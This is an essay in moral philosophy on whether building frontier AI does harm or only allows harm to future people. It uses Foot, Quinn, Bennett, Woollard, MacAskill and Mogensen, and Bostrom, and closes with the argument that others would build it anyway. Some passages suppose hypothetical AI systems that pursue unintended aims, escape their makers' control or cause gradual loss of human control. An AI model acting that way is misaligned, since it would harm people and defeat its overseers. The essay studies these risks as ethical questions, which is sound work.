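# Doing and allowing harm to future people in the choice to build or pause frontier AI

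## The distinction between doing and allowing harm, and the choice over frontier AI

In moral philosophy, a person does harm when their own conduct brings it about, and allows harm when they fail to prevent a harm that their conduct does not bring about. Many people think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about where to draw the line between the two and whether the distinction matters as much as people think.

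The distinction between doing and allowing harm bears on whether a few companies and governments should keep building frontier AI (the most capable general AI systems of the day and their planned successors) or pause that work, temporarily or indefinitely. On one natural description, a company that builds a system which wrecks the future does harm to people not yet conceived, while a company that waits only allows disease and other dangers to continue. If that description is right, building needs a stronger justification than waiting. Whether it is right depends on several questions that are easy to confuse with one another.

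### Pushing a boulder and not stopping one

Fiona Woollard's *If This Is My Body* (2013) describes two cases. In both, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital at once. In Non-Interpose, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is stuck in its path. Bob could stop it by driving his car in front of it, but he would then reach the hospital too late. He leaves the boulder alone, and it kills Victor. In Push, a stationary boulder blocks Bob's only route to the hospital. Bob pushes it aside, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor.

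Victor dies in both cases, and in both Bob could have spared him only by losing his own life. Yet most people think Bob may refuse to use his car as a barrier but may not push the boulder. Woollard writes that the obvious explanation is that Bob does harm to Victor when he pushes the boulder and merely allows harm when he does not put his car in the way.

The general claim behind that explanation is the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm. (Warren Quinn named it in 1989, as far as Unruh (2020) could establish in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*.) The claim is comparative, so someone who accepts it can still think that a large enough good justifies doing harm, and that some failures to prevent harm are inexcusable. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, imagines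 a mountain rescuer driving two dying men to hospital. The rescuer may leave a third man in the path of a boulder, because the two would die if the rescuer stopped. But if the boulder blocks the road, the rescuer may not push it at the third man to get through, even though the same two lives depend on it.

The Doctrine concerns what it takes to justify a harm, and does not rank unjustified harms by blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* includes Quinn's comparison with the right to keep people out of one's home. It takes less to override that right when the police want to come in than when a neighbour does, but an unjustified break-in by the police is no less bad. Similarly, a government that let people die for no good reason could not defend itself by saying that it had only allowed their deaths. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reject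 the Doctrine.

The same encyclopedia entry separates this question from several others that get mixed up with it, all of which come up in arguments about AI. Whether someone does or allows harm does not depend on intention. No AI company is trying to cause extinction, but a driver who runs someone over by accident has still killed her, and a man who deliberately lets a child drown in order to inherit has allowed a death, even though he intended it. Probability does not settle the question either. A poisoner whose dose had a one in five chance of failing has still killed her victim if it works, so low odds of disaster do not turn a builder's doing harm into allowing it. The difficulty of avoiding the harm is also a separate matter, since throwing a life preserver is easy and holding back from killing can be hard. So is the wrongness of the conduct, since killing in self-defence is a permissible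 doing and leaving one's own children unfed is an appalling case of allowing. Showing that a pause would be a terrible policy therefore does not show that it would do harm rather than allow it.

Woollard argues that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is not the same as the distinction between acting and keeping still, using a case from Jeff McMahan. A man who needs an expensive operation to avoid disfigurement seizes a rich stranger's wallet, and the stranger chases him and takes it back. The stranger has acted, yet he merely allows the disfigurement. Philippa Foot, whose 1967 paper began the modern debate, gave an opposite example, in which an actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up. Philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases, and they have rival theories of what makes an act a doing. But the cases are reason enough to distrust the argument that only building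 AI can do harm because building is an act and pausing is not. Pausing could also involve an act, such as a treaty that shut down data centres.

### Why the Doctrine is not enough

In the cases so far, a person weighs doing harm against allowing other harm. An AI company will also say that it does a great deal of good. The Doctrine alone is not enough to answer this, as another of Foot's cases shows.

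In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) discuss a case they call Rescue. A driver is hurrying to the beach in a jeep to save five people from the incoming tide. The only route that will get her there in time is a narrow, rocky path, and someone walking on it cannot get out of the way. She must either drive on, killing the walker, or stop and let the five drown. Most people believe it would be wrong to drive on.

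The Doctrine seems to explain this, because we can use it to hold that killing the walker is worse than letting the five die. Shelly Kagan saw a gap in the explanation, and MacAskill and Mogensen agree with him. By driving on, the driver kills one person and also saves five, and the saving is as much her doing as the killing. The Doctrine covers how harm done compares with harm allowed, but not how it compares with good done. So a passenger could accept that killing is worse than letting die and still urge her to drive on, arguing that she would do five times as much good as harm.

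To answer the passenger, the driver needs a further principle, the harm-benefit asymmetry, which holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to confer an equal benefit. This principle compares two things an agent does, harming and benefiting. It lets the driver reply that saving one life does not make up for taking another. Neither principle determines how many lives must be saved to outweigh taking one, so someone who accepts both could still think the driver should drive on if there were a million people on the beach.

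The leaders of an AI company are more like the driver in Rescue than like Bob, who wants only to save himself. They expect to cure other people's diseases and will count the cures among the things they do, so a critic who relies on the Doctrine alone has an incomplete case against them. The comparison with Rescue is imperfect, however, because the walker has nothing to gain from the drive, whereas people alive today would bear the risk from AI and would also get the cures if it went well.

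MacAskill and Mogensen also argue that, other things being equal, reasons to benefit people are no stronger than reasons to allow people to benefit. Suppose a woman has a vial of medicine with which she can save one person, and someone else, in a place she cannot enter, could save five with the same vial. Clearly she should let the other person have it. By the same reasoning, a company that wants to be first with a cure has no additional reason to build frontier AI just because the cure would be its own work.

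### What each side says

Critics of building frontier AI say that its developers impose a risk of catastrophe on everyone, including people not yet born, who have no say in the decision. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that disaster is almost certain if anyone creates superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. They want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Other critics base their case on much lower odds, and ask what could justify exposing the whole species to even a one in ten chance of annihilation. The campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should act now and not wait for another warning shot. Similar concerns apply outside AI, and Unruh counts the development of technology,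 along with climate and food policy, among the present decisions that may harm people in the far future.

The strongest case against waiting comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In response to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom argues that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, only later. He thinks waiting isn't safe either, because without superintelligence 170,000 people die every day and other technologies keep adding to the risks civilisation faces. Some writers liken building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

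In his simplest model, people alive today have on average 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

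Much of this result comes from what Bostrom leaves out. He counts only people who already exist and sets later generations aside for other work, so extinction is no worse in his model than the deaths of everyone now alive. He also gives a year of life lost to AI the same weight as a year lost to disease. A believer in the Doctrine denies that they are equal, and so could accept all his figures but reject his conclusion. And a heart patient chooses the risk for himself, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing it for everyone. Bostrom does not oppose all delay. For many settings of his fuller models, the best course is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before full deployment.

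Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes part of each side's case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. His own father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. But he also calls building AI too fast "reckless". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on the choices of AI builders and the societies that govern AI. He means this as a reason for hope, but it also makes the remaining risk harder to describe as something that builders merely fail to prevent.

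Each side describes the other as doing harm rather than allowing it. The critics speak of exposing the species to annihilation, and Amodei speaks of depriving humanity. But one can deprive people only of what they have or have some claim to. For example, somebody who keeps both his kidneys has not deprived a stranger of one. Describing the loss of cures that do not yet exist as deprivation does not settle whether anyone has a claim to them, which is part of the dispute.

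### The options, and where they stand

As of early December 2026, the leading companies are still building frontier AI. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and will wait longer if its safety work falls short. But Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". In September, Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

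"Building" and "pausing" each cover several choices, and different people make them. At least six need a separate verdict:

- Train a stronger model, which creates the system without yet putting it to use.
- Use it internally, for instance to help build its successor, as AI companies have begun to do.
- Release it to customers, who then make choices of their own about what to do with it.
- Decline to build, either for good or, like Anthropic until January, for a while.
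- Stop midway, partway through a training run or after people have come to rely on the system.
- Forbid others to build, by law or treaty; a compulsory pause of this kind is a ban.

An agreement to slow down together falls between declining to build alone and forbidding everyone to build. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. They wrote that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down by itself. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that in September major developers backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, while policymakers remained divided.

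### An example with numbers

Suppose that building frontier AI now carries a 5% risk of human extinction, and that a two-year pause would cut the risk to 4%. Suppose also that successful AI would prevent the roughly 170,000 deaths that now occur each day.

The daily death toll is Bostrom's figure, and everything else is illustrative. Nobody has measured the chance that AI will cause extinction. The assumption that AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived favors building, because no technology would do that. The fall in risk from 5% to 4%, if anything, understates the benefit of a pause, since Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong.

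The pause in this example lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, leaving a 4% risk when the builders go ahead after two years. The losses from the pause fall almost entirely on people alive today, since they are the ones who would die during those two years. Extinction would kill everyone living at the time and prevent later generations from existing, which may or may not count as a harm to them. Under a permanent ban, people born decades from now would also die of diseases that AI might have ended.

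The example also omits rivals who build during the pause, other dangers that grow in the meantime, and catastrophes short of extinction, in which future people still exist but live in lastingly worse conditions.

### The order of the questions

We cannot give extra weight to done harm in figures like these until we know which harms are done and which are only allowed. In Foot's best-known case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates it, the driver of a runaway trolley must steer it into one man or into five. On Foot's view, he kills whichever way he steers, so the Doctrine gives him no reason to favour either track and he may turn towards the one. If building and pausing frontier AI both turned out to do harm, or both only to allow it, the extra weight would likewise give no reason to favour either.

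The first question is whether each option does harm or only allows it. For building, the answer may depend on whether a rival would build the same system anyway. The answer for a pause may likewise differ between a government that forbids building and a company that declines to build. Stopping midway is harder to classify, because a company that has set a danger in motion and fails to halt it is doing what Unruh calls letting oneself do harm, which she treats as a separate challenge to the Doctrine.

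A policy on frontier AI will change who is born on a vast scale, since, as MacAskill and Mogensen point out, even a drive to the supermarket can do so by shifting the timing of a conception somewhere. If the people who live in a damaged future would not otherwise have existed, it is hard to say how anyone has wronged them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it means there may be less harm to classify as done or allowed than there seemed.

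Risk should be considered only after that question is answered, because nobody can say how much a 5% chance of a harm counts without knowing what the harm is and who would suffer it. Together, the answers form a test worth trying on ordinary conduct before we trust it on AI. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the Doctrine and the harm-benefit asymmetry together imply that people should do as little as possible with their lives. Unruh thinks that the Doctrine avoids this result. If she is wrong, even a trip to buy milk would be wrong by the same reasoning, so a verdict against building AI would mean little.

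The last question is how many allowed deaths should count as equal to one death that results from doing harm. Anyone who starts with this question must decide which deaths to multiply by the weight, and that decision assumes an answer to every earlier question.

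## Deciding whether building frontier AI does harm

Building a frontier AI system is plainly an action, but so is taking back a stolen wallet, which may merely allow harm. What matters is how the builder's conduct connects to the harm, and there are at least four ways in which it might:

- A user misuses the model. Someone gets a released model to help design a pathogen, and then spreads it.
- The system itself acts harmfully. It pursues an aim that its makers did not intend and does damage that nobody can undo.
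- Many adopters gradually give up control. Firms and governments hand one decision after another to AI, until the people who come after them cannot take the decisions back.
- A rival speeds up in response. It cuts its own safety work to catch up, and its system causes the disaster.

Each case assumes that the harm would not have happened without the first company's system. A builder's claim that others would have built it anyway raises a separate difficulty.

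### Four accounts of doing harm

Philippa Foot traced each death to a sequence of events and asked how the agent was related to it. On her account, an agent does harm by starting the sequence or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. An agent merely allows harm by not stopping the sequence when they could, or by removing an obstacle that was holding it back, which Foot called enabling.

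An agent can allow harm even if the danger was not there before he acted. In an example from Warren Quinn, a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace rushes off one day to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The man has only allowed the death, yet it seems odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before the man left. *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (Woollard 2008) argues that the best version of Foot's account survives objections based on such cases, because it depends on whether the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to the harm and not on when that sequence began. The man did not cause the cold that kills his neighbour. A harmful AI system, by contrast, runs only because a company trained it and switched it on, so the company has started the sequence.

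Misuse is harder to classify. Suppose a man wants to spread a deadly disease and lacks only the expertise, which a model then supplies. We could say that the model enabled his plan by removing an obstacle, in which case the company only allowed the harm, or that it sustained a plan that would otherwise have failed, in which case the company did harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Woollard's complaint that Foot does not explain how to tell enabling from sustaining. Sustaining seems the better description if the man followed instructions that the model wrote, because those instructions are then among the causes of the deaths and not just the removal of an obstacle.

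Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argued that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. People who allow harm are usually doing something else at the time, so he classified conduct by the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. One contribution is less direct than another if it matters only because it explains the other. When a mountain rescuer drives past a trapped man, who then dies, the rescuer's most direct contribution is an inaction, because his driving matters only as the reason he did not stop.

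An AI company could be in the same position as the rescuer if its engineers were so busy with a new model that they failed to warn anyone about a dangerous flaw in a competitor's. Building the new model would contribute to the harm only by explaining why the engineers gave no warning, so the company would be allowing harm. But if the new model itself caused the harm, the company's most direct contribution would be building and running that model, so the company would be doing harm.

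Quinn did little to explain what makes something an action, as Jonathan Bennett objected. Bennett's own test starts with the least informative fact about someone's behaviour that is enough to complete an explanation of the harm. If a man goes jogging while a woman drowns, the fact that he jogged would complete an explanation of her death, but so would the less informative fact that he did not pull her out. Such a fact is negative if most of the ways the person could have moved would have made it true, and positive if most would have made it false. Nearly all the ways the man could have moved would have left the woman in the water, so the fact is negative and he allows her death. Very few movements put salt on a slug, so if someone kills a slug with salt, the fact is positive and they make its death happen.

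A company has no body to move, so applying Bennett's test means counting the ways its staff could have used their time and computers. Most of those would not have produced and released a model that can design a pathogen, so the test treats the resulting harm as something the company does rather than allows. The test counts every possible course of action, however improbable, so it doesn't matter that a company founded to build AI was always likely to build it. But there is no natural way to count everything a company could have done, so the result is reliable only when a large majority of the options fall on one side. Bennett also thought that the distinction between doing and allowing, as he drew it, had no moral importance in itself. Anyone who agrees has no reason to give harm extra weight because a builder does it rather than allows it.

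Woollard thinks the distinction does matter. She keeps Foot's sequences but holds that only substantial facts can belong to them. These are usually positive facts, such as that a boulder is rolling downhill. Negative facts, such as that no wall stands in its way, are normally background conditions. An agent does harm if an unbroken chain of substantial facts runs from his behaviour to the harm. If his behaviour contributes to the harm only through a background condition, he merely allows it, even if he drives his own car out of the boulder's path, because he only brings about the absence of a barrier.

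Some absences do count as substantial. If someone takes a skydiver's parachute before the jump, its absence is part of what kills him, because the parachute was his own protection. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (Blair 2015) describes another kind from Woollard's later book, the absence of something everyone takes for granted. If Smith sucks all the oxygen out of Jones's house, the lack of oxygen is part of the sequence that kills Jones.

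These exceptions affect the gradual loss of control, in which people lose the power to overrule machines. Woollard treats a barrier that a third party provides for the victim as the victim's own. If people today maintain courts and legislatures partly for later generations, then anyone who strips these institutions of their power may be removing protection that belongs to future people. It is a stretch to say that people own anything before they are conceived, but less of a stretch to say that one generation can set something aside for the next.

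Woollard adds a condition that is important for AI. We do not usually say that someone did harm if the sequence from their action to the harm depended on a string of unlikely coincidences or ran wholly through another person's independent will. She leaves open whether this matters morally.

### Verdicts on the four routes

None of these philosophers gave a verdict on the four routes from a laboratory to harm, but their accounts seem to imply the following.

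| Route to harm | Foot | Quinn | Bennett | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user misuses the model | Probably doing: the model's help sustains a plan that would have failed. Allowing, if it only removed an obstacle. | An action, but probably outside the Doctrine, because the user's wrongdoing is closer to the harm. | Positive, since few of the company's options put this model in the user's hands. Not "harming" if the route runs wholly through the user's will. | The facts form a chain, but it passes through the user's independent will, so probably not doing. |
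| The system itself acts harmfully | Doing: the company starts the sequence. | Doing: building and running the system explains the harm directly. | Doing: few of the company's options leave this system running. | Doing, unless the system has an independent will of its own. |
| Many adopters give up control | Doing, for as long as the company sustains the process by supplying and running the systems. | Doing: selling is an action, and adopters who choose reasonably commit no wrong that would shield the seller. | Positive, if the loss depends on this company's systems. The adopters' wills raise the same doubt as the user's. | Unclear: it depends on whether the lost control was future people's protection, and on how independently the adopters choose. |
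| A rival speeds up in response | Probably not doing: the rival starts the fatal sequence, and the company only gives it a reason to hurry. | An action, but outside the Doctrine if the rival is reckless. | Positive, since few options provoke the rival. Not "harming" if the route runs wholly through the rival's will. | Probably not doing: the chain runs through the rival's independent will. |

Accounts of doing and allowing harm come closest to agreement on harm caused by the AI system itself. The case that builders would do harm is therefore strongest when the critic fears that superintelligence will act against humanity. Critics who fear terrorists or a race between companies have to explain why the builders would be doing harm even though other people's choices come between building the system and the harm.

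People's moral views may also influence whether they classify behaviour as doing or allowing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which Fiery Cushman and colleagues found this effect. An employee who already thinks her company reckless may be too quick to say it is doing harm, and a director who is proud of the work may resist that description even when it is accurate. It is safer to write out the steps from the laboratory to the harm before using either word.

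### Other people's choices

Quinn suggested that the Doctrine should not cover harms that are far from our own conduct and "more directly traceable to the wrongful agency" of people closer to the event. This exception would help an AI company whose customer used its system to make a weapon. But it applies only if someone closer to the harm acted wrongly. A hospital that lets an AI system plan its staffing does nothing wrong, and perhaps neither do the thousands of other institutions that do something similar. If together they give up control that nobody can recover, there may be no wrongdoer closer to the harm than the builder, in which case the exception would not help the builder.

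MacAskill and Mogensen reject the clause. They grant that it often sounds wrong to say that someone did harm when another person carried it out. Saying that Charles Manson killed many people may give the false impression that he held the knife. But we readily say that Hitler and Stalin killed millions, because everyone knows that they acted through others. MacAskill and Mogensen think such statements sound wrong only because of what a listener might infer, and that this is no evidence about what matters morally.

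MacAskill and Mogensen support this with a case they call Arms Trader. A brutal dictatorship wants to buy weapons from you, and you foresee that it will use them to murder civilians. If you refuse, a competitor will sell them instead. Most of us think you should still refuse. MacAskill and Mogensen explain this by the Doctrine, since selling the weapons would make you an active party to the victims' suffering. That explanation works only if you can do harm through someone else's free choice.

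Another explanation is that helping a murderer may be wrong even though the murderer alone does the killing. Arms Trader would then show that complicity is wrong, without refuting Quinn's clause. The difference between killing and complicity may not matter much to a company deciding what to release, because complicity in mass murder also needs a very strong justification. It matters more when weighing harm done against harm allowed, because a weight meant for killing may not suit complicity.

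Arms Trader also resembles some routes to harm more than others. The trader supplies the weapons, as a company supplies the model that a terrorist misuses. The trader knows what the buyer will do, while the company expects very few of its millions of customers to be dangerous. That is a difference in probability, not in the kind of act. A company whose rival speeds up has not supplied the rival with anything, unless it published its methods. It is more like a shopkeeper whose success leads a competitor to sell spoiled meat.

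Bennett had a subtler test for when another person's part in the sequence matters. If a servant unknowingly carries poisoned food to the table, the poisoner still does harm, because the sequence runs through the servant's action but not his will. Woollard adds that we naturally say Queen Elizabeth I killed Mary, Queen of Scots, though a subordinate swung the axe. The subordinate chose to obey, but he killed Mary because Elizabeth had ordered it, so his will was not independent enough to prevent Elizabeth from counting as Mary's killer.

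This seems a better guide to AI than a blanket exemption. A doctor who follows a model's confident but mistaken advice is like the servant, and the company does harm to the patient. A terrorist, by contrast, has a purpose of his own. The adopters who gradually give up control fall between these cases. If they hand over decisions because the company assured them that its systems were safe, the company supplied their reasons, and their choices do little to separate it from the resulting harm. Their choices do more to separate it if they ignored its warnings.

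Unruh mentions a different proposal to replace the distinction between doing and allowing harm with one between proximate and other causes of harm. On that view, a builder would usually avoid the stricter standard when a user or a rival acts last. This would be true even when the builder had misled the person who acted last, unless we stretched the meaning of "proximate" to prevent it.

### The system as an agent

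If an AI system acts harmfully, its builder might say that the AI made the decision. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard considers a similar question about driverless cars, where a machine rather than a person decides whether to swerve, and sets out two views of such machines. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that they are not agents, because acting for a reason requires beliefs or desires, which require consciousness. They consider autonomous machines more like natural disasters than people. Christian List thinks that artificial systems can have beliefs and desires, and that people could design them to be morally responsible.

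Whether or not the system is an agent, the builder has little basis for claiming that it merely allowed the harm. If the system is not an agent, no one's will comes between the company and the harm, just as if the company had set off a landslide. If the system is an agent, its will is hardly independent of the company that shaped it in training. Parents also shape their children, and nobody thinks a murderer's parents have killed, but the company trains the system for a commercial purpose, runs it on its own machines and keeps a switch that stops it. A system that defies its makers is more independent than Elizabeth's obedient subordinate, but the company still chose to create and run an agent whose aims it had failed to check.

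MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a case from Frances Kamm in which no human decides to kill. A town is considering buying an ambulance with an on-board AI. If someone is in the way while the ambulance is hurrying to hospital, the AI will make it impossible to stop whenever running that person over would save a greater number on board. Everyone in the town might be safer with this ambulance. MacAskill and Mogensen think the town still must not use it, for the same reason the driver in Rescue must not run over the walker. They think so even if the town wants the ambulance only for its efficiency, not to get around the rule against killing.

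The town knows what its ambulance will do, but the harm that people fear from frontier AI is behaviour that its makers did not want and could not predict. Woollard notices a similar gap in the work of Talbot and his colleagues, who discuss programming a machine to violate someone's rights but do not discuss failing to program it to respect them. In one of her examples, a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver, distracted or too frightened, does not swerve. She does not intend the car to hit anyone and may not move at all, but we would still treat her as doing harm, because we treat the car as an extension of her body. By contrast, a man who sees a log rolling towards his enemy and gladly leaves it alone only allows harm. He wants the harm and could prevent it, but he has no connection to the log.

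It is unsettled whether an AI company has the same relation to its model as the driver has to her car. Woollard thinks that existing concepts may not determine who counts as doing what a driverless car does, and that societies may need conventions to decide. But she rules out the convention that no constraint applies. Suppose a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital, and a pedestrian is trapped in the road ahead. The car must stop, and the simplest explanation is that driving on would be a kind of doing harm.

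If a company chose to run a system that it might lose control of, the loss of control is part of the harmful sequence, just as a driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window still runs over the people she hits. One natural convention would hold people responsible for whatever a machine does while they can still adjust it and switch it off. Woollard draws a version of this convention from Sven Nyholm, who wants designers to make sure that people keep such control. It would be perverse as a complete rule for frontier AI, because a company could then escape responsibility by building something it could not stop.

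### Harm by a mechanism nobody can trace

People sometimes demand that critics of AI say exactly how it would cause a catastrophe. The demand is fair when the issue is how likely a catastrophe is, but someone could also use it to deny that the builder would be doing harm at all.

MacAskill and Mogensen consider an argument that when a harm is remote and complicated, the agent has almost certainly not done it. On Woollard's account, an agent does harm only if every link between the agent and the harm is a substantial fact. In a long enough chain, some link seems likely to fail this condition. For example, if a chain had 500 links and each independently had a 99% chance of being substantial, the chance that all of them were would be 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. The argument would work equally well against any account that imposes a condition on every link.

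MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a case they call Mystery Box. An illusionist invites you on stage and shows you a large box with a button on top. He says the box contains a machine with millions of mechanisms, and he has no idea how they work. He knows only that if you press the button, the person in the middle of the front row will die. If you press it and she dies, you have clearly done harm to her, even though nobody could identify any of the steps between the button and her death. So something must be wrong with the argument, though they do not claim to know which step is mistaken.

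A neural network is reasonably similar to the box in Mystery Box. If a company runs one and it kills people, the company cannot deny that it did harm just because no one understands what happened inside the network. But Mystery Box gives critics only limited support, because you know before pressing the button that somebody will die, whereas nobody knows that frontier AI will cause a catastrophe. The box also contains only machinery, so the case does not resolve the earlier doubts that arise when the unknown links include the decisions of users, adopters or rivals.

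### Missing safeguards

A company can do harm, rather than merely allow it, even when its failure can be described as an omission, such as not running a test or not fitting a filter that would have blocked a dangerous request. After an accident, a company may describe its failure this way, which makes the harm sound like one it allowed. But someone who drives a car without brakes and runs over a pedestrian has done harm, even though she also failed to stop.

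Woollard reaches the principle behind this through a puzzle about guns. In most guns, a part called the sear holds back a spring, and pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way. Her account as first stated therefore implies, absurdly, that a man who fires his own gun merely allows the bullet to kill, because he only removes a barrier that belongs to him. She answers that the sear is more than a barrier because it is part of the mechanism that creates the threat. She amends the account so that when someone's property is part of what does the harm, the absence of a barrier in that property can also be part of the harmful sequence.

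So if a company's own model does the harm, leaving out the filter counts as part of what the company did. If the company instead invents a good filter and refuses to share it with a rival whose model then does harm, the threat is the rival's model. The company may withhold its filter, much as Bob may keep the car out of the boulder's path. Woollard also thinks that a duty to stop one's own property from harming people does not put that property at their service, as a duty to rescue them would. A company therefore cannot object to safeguards by saying that they force its engineers to work for strangers.

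In another of Woollard's cases, a woman who is fed up with car thieves removes the brake cable from her car. A thief steals it, cannot stop on a steep hill and dies. The woman seems to have done harm. On the account in Woollard's later book, this is because people take it for granted that cars have brakes. Blair objects that this makes too much depend on what is normal. Suppose that owners in the woman's neighbourhood regularly remove their brake cables, and that thieves know this and steal cars anyway. A missing cable would no longer be surprising, so on Woollard's account the woman would merely have allowed the thief's death, which Blair thinks is the wrong result.

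Blair's objection is serious for AI because people have few settled expectations about it. If companies routinely released models without safeguards, each could say that nobody had expected any, and the worse the industry behaved, the less harm any company would count as doing. Woollard's answer to the puzzle about guns seems to avoid this problem, because it depends on the agent's own property doing the killing, whatever people have come to expect of that property. The thieves in Blair's version at least know and accept the danger, whereas people who die because a stranger misused an AI model have not accepted any.

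### Research, training, internal use and release

Whether AI development does harm depends on the stage, and the usual mistake in this debate is to treat all the stages as one act.

Research that ends in a published method can lead to harm only if others decide to use the method. Arms Trader offers little guidance here, since the researcher does not know her readers and most of them will do nothing dangerous. Some research, such as the study of how models go wrong, may even stop a harmful sequence. It would be strange to say that someone who does this work is doing harm because she takes part in AI development.

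After training, any harm still depends on someone running, releasing or stealing the system. Until then, the company is like the owner of a loaded gun in a safe. The exception is that a company can provoke a rival to speed up by announcing a training run, before there is a model for anyone to use.

Using a model only internally keeps it away from malicious customers. But if the model itself acts harmfully, the company has the weakest excuse when the use is internal, because the model is running on the company's computers for the company's purposes and no customer has made any choice. A company that uses a model to help build its successor is about as directly involved in what that model does as a driver is in what her car does.

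Once a model is released, other people use and adopt it, and the form of release affects whether the company does harm or merely allows it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers sustains, in Foot's sense, whatever the model is doing for as long as it leaves the servers on. If it publishes the model so that anyone can run a copy, it may be unable to stop the harm later. It cannot then say that it only failed to intervene, because its only contribution was to start the sequence that led to the harm.

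We can also divide the work too finely. If the same company trains and releases a model, we have to judge the two acts together. The company might argue that training harmed nobody, that release only made the model available, and that the customer caused the harm. But a poisoner who bought the poison on Monday and poured it on Tuesday cannot defend herself by saying that nobody died on Monday. Unlike the director who approved both steps, an engineer who worked only on the training can fairly say that she did not decide to release the model.

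## Judging a builder who says that others would build it anyway

A company could admit that it would be doing harm if its system killed people, but still argue that stopping would save nobody because a rival would soon build the same system. Many people who work on frontier AI rely on some form of this argument, including people who think the technology may kill everyone.

The argument starts from the counterfactual account of harm, on which an act harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it. Its second premise is the prediction that if this laboratory or employee stopped, rivals would build the same system, with the same effects on future people. So stopping would make no future person better off, and taking part does them no harm.

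People use the argument to defend three different claims. One is that the builder makes no difference. Another is that it makes things slightly worse, perhaps because an extra competitor brings the dangerous system forward by a few months. The third is that it makes things better, because it is more careful than whoever would replace it. A builder cannot hold all three at once, because if its greater care changes what happens, its rival would not have built the same system.

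Some builders say that their work makes things only slightly worse. This defense fails because they concede that some people would be better off if they stopped. The difference also may not be small. A company that brought human extinction forward by three months would take three months of life from each of about eight billion people, or two billion years in total.

### When the builder changes nothing

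Most people agree with MacAskill and Mogensen that in Arms Trader you should refuse to arm the dictatorship, even though a competitor would do it instead. If they are right, making no difference is not a complete defence, whether the wrong is doing harm or being complicit in it.

But Arms Trader does not test a builder's claim to be more careful than its competitors. Suppose the competitor would sell the dictator nerve gas, which the dictator would not buy if you sold him rifles. Fewer civilians would die if you sold him the rifles. Some people would still refuse, but it is no longer obvious whether you should sell.

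Molly Gardner, in *A Deontological Approach to Future Consequences*, explains why someone might have a reason to hold back even if others would go ahead anyway. Her case, Technology 2, follows one in which people owe their existence to the technology that harms them. A useful new technology does no harm if fewer than 25,000 people use it, but 1,000 future people will get cancer if between 25,000 and 50,000 use it, 2,000 if between 50,000 and 75,000 do, and so on. Another 36,703 people will use it, so 1,000 future people will get cancer whether or not you use it too.

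Gardner thinks you still have a reason not to use it. In her view, your reason depends on whether your act causes a harm, and an act that is part of a larger event is a cause of whatever that event causes. If two assassins stab a man to death, and neither wound alone would have killed him, each has caused his death. Similarly, the 36,704 users together cause the cancers, so each user is a cause of them.

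One could object that 25,000 users would have been enough, so the other 11,704 contributed nothing. Gardner replies that if Billy breaks a bottle with a rock thrown at 80 miles an hour, when 50 would have been enough, nobody thinks that only part of his throw broke the bottle. A critic might then say that the cause was a group of just 25,000 users, which did not include you. But this assumes that an act can be part of a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. In Gardner's counterexample, Alice and Ben stab someone to death while a third assassin, Carl, stands ready to take Ben's place. The victim would have died without Ben, yet Ben plainly helped to cause the death. An AI company with rivals close behind it is in much the same position.

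Gardner gives replaceability some weight. Other things being equal, she thinks the reason against causing a harm is weaker if the victim would have suffered it anyway. If exactly 24,999 other people used the technology, whether the cancers occurred would depend on you, and you would have a much stronger reason to abstain. She admits she has no general rule for deciding which acts belong to the event that causes a harm. This gap matters for AI because the engineers who train a fatal model clearly belong to the event, but it is less clear whether a competitor whose published research helped them also does.

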